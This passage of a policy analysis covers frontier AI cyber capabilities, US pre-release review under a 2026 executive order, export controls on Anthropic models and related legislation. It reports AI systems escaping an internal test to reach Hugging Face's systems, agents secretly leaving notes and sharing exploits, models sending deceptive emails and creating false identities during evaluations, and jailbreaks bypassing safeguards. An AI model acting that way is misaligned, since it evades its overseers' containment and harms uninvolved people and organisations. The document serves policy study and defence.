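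Two other limits matter more for infrastructure. First, Anthropic chose these firms because many others depend on their software, and Microsoft's results with the model are weak evidence of what a water company would achieve. Second, CVE records don't show who installed the patch, so in Mosk's data a repair that reaches every Chrome user in days counts the same as one that a hospital will install next year.

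### How soon other models caught up

Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one within weeks. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, in two of ten attempts. According to Digital Watch, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

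GPT-5.5 did not by itself end the defenders' advantage, because OpenAI also keeps its model on its own servers, filters requests and can ban users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI described this gap as time for defenders to prepare. An attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost about $46, roughly half as much as with the older Claude models that performed similarly.

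In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never reached the highest level, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, far less often than the best closed models.

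The result probably slightly overstates how useful the closed models would be to attackers, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes, although it solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set.

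By late summer the gap had closed further. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also reserved some exploit features for vetted security partners, eWeek reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Such restrictions become much less effective once the weights are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

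Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their capability results are specific. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. By this measure, Anthropic's restrictions had therefore limited access to comparable capability for less than five months.

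Other measures give a somewhat longer lead. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, uses an index that combines many tests. Counted back from August, CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview, and Barry's puts it slightly behind. Either way, the newest closed models are still well ahead. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

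That remaining lead helps defenders find new flaws first, but it doesn't protect operators from flaws that are already known. A pumping station running software with a known flaw is at risk if an attacker's model can exploit it, even if someone else has a better model.

### Firms outside the program

In Mosk's data, five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the flaws in Chinese firms' products. Most of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which they add to large networks of infected devices. These networks can attack targets in any country, so the flaws also endanger people who own no Chinese equipment. Outside researchers reported more flaws in Chinese code after the launch, but the estimated increase is based on very few people.

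Open-weight models partly make up for the exclusion. The release of GLM-5.3 ended the members' head start, but it also gave many excluded defenders their first comparable tool. A Chinese router maker or an independent researcher can now use it to search code without asking permission. Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

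### Models inside the developer

Vetting customers does not prevent harm from the developer's own use of a model. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of an internal test. The company was running them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Meta also said that its AI had hacked another company.

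Woodward and Rogoyski object that much of the press shifted the blame away from people by describing OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. OpenAI had told the models to find complex routes through a computer system, had turned safeguards down, and had not enforced the boundaries of the test. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies deploy and contain their models. The Hugging Face case supports their argument, because no rule about which customers could use the models would have prevented it.

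### The stock of unpublished flaws

An AI developer that searches other people's software for flaws accumulates a list of ways to break into it. In May, Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about 827 confirmed flaws that it or its reviewers rated high or critical, and it had thousands more findings that nobody had checked. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warned that the program could create a database that becomes a target. The reports are unusually valuable to a thief because many include a trial exploit. A thief could also steal them from the outside firms that check the findings, since those firms need the details.

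Large vendors have always kept private lists of their own unfixed flaws. Anthropic's list is more dangerous because it covers more than a thousand projects. The surest way to shrink the list is to report flaws to maintainers sooner, but many are already overloaded.

### How much time developers could gain by waiting together

Defenders would have more time if all the leading developers held back together, but an agreement among American companies would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the relevant lead is the one that CAISI and Epoch AI measured, American developers could give defenders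 at most a matter of months by waiting together.

### What a few months are worth

Anthropic defends restricted access by arguing that a temporary advantage can have permanent results. Attackers can't use a flaw on a patched machine, however good their models later become. Mosk's main estimate is that the 13 firms disclosed about 2,000 more flaws than they otherwise would have between the April launch and the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due. The lower estimates imply 700 to 1,100. Even the lowest figure is a real gain, because these firms make the browsers, operating systems and network equipment that almost everyone uses. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same code at the same time as the vendors, and Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to stop them.

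Even a short head start clearly helped people whose software updates itself, though a longer one would have been better. The benefit is less certain for operators who patch slowly, because each published patch also shows attackers where to look. Mosk found no sign that published patches had led to more attacks, but nearly all of that evidence comes from months when attackers had no open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3.

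Since then, the cost of turning a public flaw into an attack has fallen again. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The smaller model combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. An operator still running April's software in September had gained nothing from Glasswing, and attackers had five months of extra patches to study.

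## Government access to models before release

Anthropic alone decided when to announce Mythos Preview and who could use it first. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is meant to give the US government earlier access to such models and a say in who gets them next. Most of the order instructs federal agencies. Section 2 directs them to strengthen their own systems, help operators such as rural hospitals, and set up a clearinghouse for reported flaws. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers new models and relies on their developers to cooperate.

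### How section 3 works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the procedure. They first had to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, then choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting the CISA director, the president's science adviser and others.

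Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that release, not from the public release, as many press accounts say. Had the order applied to Project Glasswing, the government could have had the model for up to a month before Microsoft and Cisco. The public would have waited longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners have the model to themselves.

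The developer and the government may also choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure. The government could therefore help decide who gets access to the most capable models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI made in their own access programs.

All of this is optional. The order states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital that officials left off the partner list could not sue under it.

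The May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review models, according to PixelMind AI, a website that recounts reporting by Axios. The site reported that several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted closer to 14 days, because foreign competitors could release models freely while American ones were under review. Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it would make the United States less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final review period is 30 days, much closer to what the companies wanted.

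### What the agencies had ready by August

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

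The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies review each model. They must keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it.

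Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the review a partial pause in the company's internal use of the model. But the word could equally refer to government employees, whose access would be limited to prevent leaks, and that would not burden the developer. Without the text, it is impossible to know which reading is correct.

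Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This was reasonable because tests of an early version can understate what the finished model does, as happened with Mythos Preview. But a developer may then learn of a serious problem a few weeks before a planned launch, when fixing it is most disruptive.

Companies that agreed to the arrangement in August were not obliged to submit any particular model. The best evidence that a government review can change a release comes from the weeks before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and a post by its chief executive, Sam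 Altman, who called the change bad news. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light".

The request therefore delayed general access by 13 days. In its statement, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI did not say what officials were worried about, so it is hard to judge whether the delay made anyone safer. Google also gave the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, Forlini reports, apparently without changing its plans.

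### The British institute and the Commerce Department

The US government was testing unreleased models well before the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after their public release. Those agreements were voluntary too, but they put a civilian office in charge. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

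Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give a civilian agency oversight of the most capable AI models. She told reporters that decisions about AI should be made where people can see and question them.

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, but it publishes many of its results. A bank's security team can read how the Zero Energy test went and which conditions favored the models. Results from the American benchmark are classified, and the order provides for sharing them only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". An infrastructure operator that is neither a developer nor a researcher would have to wait for a public warning.

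AISI has also shown that testing can cause harm. Nolan reports that during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real projects and created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring. American agencies that run models at full strength need the same precautions, and secrecy about their tests would make a similar failure harder for outsiders to discover.

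### What 30 days is long enough for

A 30-day window is too short to fix most of the flaws a new model finds. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview from March, but when the company announced the model in April, maintainers had fully patched almost none of the flaws it had found. Even at Firefox, a median of 19 days passes between a fix becoming visible and its release, which would leave only 11 of the 30 days to find the flaw, check the report and write the patch. A hospital that depends on a manufacturer for new firmware would not benefit directly from the window.

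The government could still use the 30 days to measure what the model can do, test whether its safeguards hold, search the government's own most important systems for flaws, and decide which software makers should get the model next. The partners would then do most of the repairs, so the length of the partner stage, which the order does not specify, matters more for patching than the 30 days.

Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that independent evaluators have often had too little time with a model to reach firm conclusions. Bearman wants agencies to have the full 30 days or longer for testing, and to bring in qualified outside testers, for whom the order has no apparent role. The institute broadly welcomed the order and published its researchers'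 comments the day Trump signed it.

He also wants the framework to set out how a developer must respond to the findings before sharing the model. The order contains no such rule, so a developer could take part in the whole procedure, learn that its safeguards are weak, and still release the model to its partners on schedule.

### Models that the review does not reach

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release, so the period can't be set for a model that its developer never plans to release. Joe O'Brien, also of the institute, argues that the NSA should test such models anyway. Developers use their most capable models internally first, often for a long time, and may decide to keep some in-house to speed up their own research.

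A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that they had traced the break-in to early May, when software agents being used to test an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal code store. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

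The framework also excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, which makes a check before release more valuable for these models than for any other kind. Within weeks of the August meeting, Z.ai was preparing to release GLM-5.3.

An American framework could hardly have stopped Z.ai. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made a similar point about other Chinese models, saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool". But the framework also excludes American open-weight developers. Nolan found that some of them would rather be included, because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

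### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its intelligence work, so it has rare expertise in judging whether a model's exploits would work against a real target. That work also gives it a reason to want flaws left unpatched, because it can use them to break in, while its job of protecting American networks requires getting them fixed. Under section 3, the NSA could have a powerful new tool for finding flaws up to a month before the companies that would fix them get it.

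The order makes government access subject to requirements on "use" and nondisclosure, which could bar the NSA from searching for flaws for its own operations. But the rules are in the unpublished framework, and none of the accounts of it mentions such a ban. The Treasury and CISA helped design the process and have no spying mission, yet the order gives the designation to the NSA director alone, who only has to consult others.

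The NSA has a conflict of interest, although there is no public evidence that it has abused its position. Britain has a similar problem because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, but reduces it by giving the main testing role to AISI, part of the civilian science ministry. The US government could do something similar by letting CAISI run the tests with NSA specialists on loan. It could also publish the rule on how agencies may use a submitted model without revealing anything about the benchmark.

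### The accord of 29 September

After models broke into other companies' systems in several cases, Trump invited technology executives to the White House and signed an accord with six of them. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change the legal definition for now.

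The one-page accord, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for any tendency to hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

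The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company doesn't release, which the June order largely leaves out. The accord is narrower in other ways, because none of its four layers gives the government access to a model or to an auditor's report. The layers also don't cover flaws that a model finds when its developer asks it to look for them, which is how Anthropic learned of thousands of flaws.

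Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would help to police one another, MeriTalk reported. The phrase has no legal effect, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Rivals would struggle to notice a breach because they can't see inside the company's systems. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, so one company could pass a test that another would fail. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors would need the underlying records, including how a model had changed and what it had done in use.

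A public promise can still have some legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised audits it had never commissioned might face a case. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

The companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same January date. These dates make it possible to check whether a company has acted, but not whether its auditor is demanding.

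### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside the government.

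The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

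The leaders divided the work among themselves. Michael is designing a system for developers to warn the government of break-ins and other incidents, and Ferguson is in charge of law enforcement. Clayton oversees the accord together with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Kupor is responsible for critical infrastructure, although his office manages federal employees. Geller's (2026) *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* points out that the task force Trump announced did not include CISA, the agency that deals with infrastructure operators every day. But the charter provides for coordination with the Department of Homeland Security, which CISA is part of, so the agency's knowledge may still reach the group indirectly.

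Clayton's tone is firmer than the accord's. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he argues that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he says the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force can only recommend such a requirement, which Congress or an agency with the necessary powers would have to adopt. Trahan told CNN that the effort lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

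### Whether a developer can say no

Under the framework, a developer that declines to submit a model loses only the government's help in assessing it and choosing partners. But a person familiar with the talks told Axios that in practice the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government now in effect has a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes the same complaint, calling it a "de facto licensing regime".

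The two events show that a request from this government carries a threat, whether or not officials intend one, but they don't show that the government punishes companies for declining a review. The framework did not exist in June, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger argument is that secrecy lets officials favor one company's release over a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a model, and outsiders might never find out. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review.

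The White House denies that it is overseeing models. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A voluntary scheme has practical advantages. The agencies designed this one in 60 days, while the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. A developer that takes part by choice may also show officials an unfinished model and discuss its weaknesses openly, whereas one that needs a license has reason to reveal as little as the law permits. Clayton says he wants such candid exchanges.

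Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who may use the model and how officials pick partners. The order does not classify those rules, but a White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" them. It was also unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

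Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the rules "baffling". Published rules would also help developers, because a company could cite them if an official asked for more than the rules allow. OpenAI had no published rules to cite in June.

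## Export controls and other compulsory limits

Developers can decline the review set up by the executive order of 2 June, but the US government also has powers that don't require their consent. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of these powers, export controls, which are rules on what American companies may send abroad. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Congress is now considering powers written specifically for AI.

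### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

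Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

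Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter did give a general reason: officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

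On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees, or to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

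Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic said it would give designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help with the tests, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, but Anthropic promised to expand early access while its two best models were under a license requirement, even though the June executive order had just made such access voluntary.

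### Whether the evidence justified it

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but most of those models were publicly available, so the government could have run the same check. If the result is right, attackers could still get everything the order denied them by using other models.

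Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit how Lutnick restored access, starting with a fixed list of American institutions.

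Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order before the letter went out and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would volunteer for such tests if officials might act this drastically on results the developer considered wrong.

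### Why using a remote service might count as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published lists of controlled items. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

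The rules also treat some releases of technology inside the United States as exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the same building, this counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the term covers a Canadian engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa and a foreign security analyst at a hospital in Ohio. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have satisfied the order. Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship or immigration status of every user.

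It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when someone uses its model. The user sends text to a server and gets text back. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its answers, and access to it.

The models' weights are the easiest part to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mostly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. A model's answer containing attack code might count as technology if it is necessary for developing or using another controlled item. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the June letter named the models, not any kind of answer.

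The Commerce Department's past opinions weaken the case that it can control remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control. The need for a bill suggests that the department does not already have that power.

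Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because existing rules allow a company to give foreign nationals in the United States a compiled program, even though a determined engineer could partly reconstruct the protected source code from it.

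The order's worldwide reach is also hard to justify. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented but accepts that the underlying worry has some factual basis, because the models can reportedly attack computer systems.

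On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which left the court little to decide. Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, and it is unclear whether a court would uphold it.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House limited the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without using any legal power, through a request from two of its offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to begin with 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

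teiss quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". OpenAI also warned that such limits keep the best tools from cyber defenders and from partners in other countries.

On 26 June, both companies ended up with a list of customers that officials had approved. For an organisation missing from the lists, the main difference was whether there was an order to challenge in court. Legion could sue over the order to Anthropic, but the White House kept companies from using GPT-5.6 without issuing one.

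### What the order meant for allies

Project Glasswing had members abroad when the order arrived, but the exemptions of 26 June went only to US organisations. By 30 June the license requirement no longer applied to either model, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to give its international partners access to Mythos 5.

The direct harm to allied defenders was probably small. Both models had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about the effects of a longer withdrawal. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Every other government therefore depends on a foreign company and that company's government.

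A withdrawal also affects defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use open-weight models or get closed ones under false pretences. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, and the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in their attacks on about 30 organisations. A European power company that obeys the law cannot get a closed model that way, so it could lose its best defensive tool while its attackers keep theirs. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight.

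Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries should respond by training their own frontier models. Doing so costs billions of dollars, and the cost grows every year. Even Britain, which has strong researchers and a respected testing institute, is not attempting it. They recommend that operators of critical systems use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Operators should store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to that model. A national computing facility to run such models for government and infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

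Open-weight models have limits as a fallback. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, far more than a water company owns. In July the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, partly because a government can close a download site as easily as a remote service.

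Their main request is that Washington guarantee access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when it restricts a model for the public. They also want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, and remedies for those who lose access. The second June letter shows that officials can compile a list of exempt organisations within two weeks, so the administrative work is manageable. Agreeing on the names would be harder, since one of the reported reasons for the order was a partner in South Korea, a US ally.

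Allies might not trust a guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

### The proposals in Congress

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected that the order did not follow a process set out in law. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October it was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

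The main competing bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July. Its basic rules apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text was therefore still the only complete version at the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI.

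Both proposals would require outside testing and create a power to stop a model, but neither would require developers to get a license for each model. The bill's official summary lists no duty to give defenders access, and published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't mention one. The table compares these tools, including those Congress would have to design from scratch.

| Tool | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Open-weight and foreign models |
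|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing each model (in neither proposal) | A government agency | The developer shows that the model meets a standard | Release waits for approval | Can stop an American developer before it publishes weights; weak against developers abroad |
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate if there is no time for notice | Can stop further distribution by the developer but can't recall copies |
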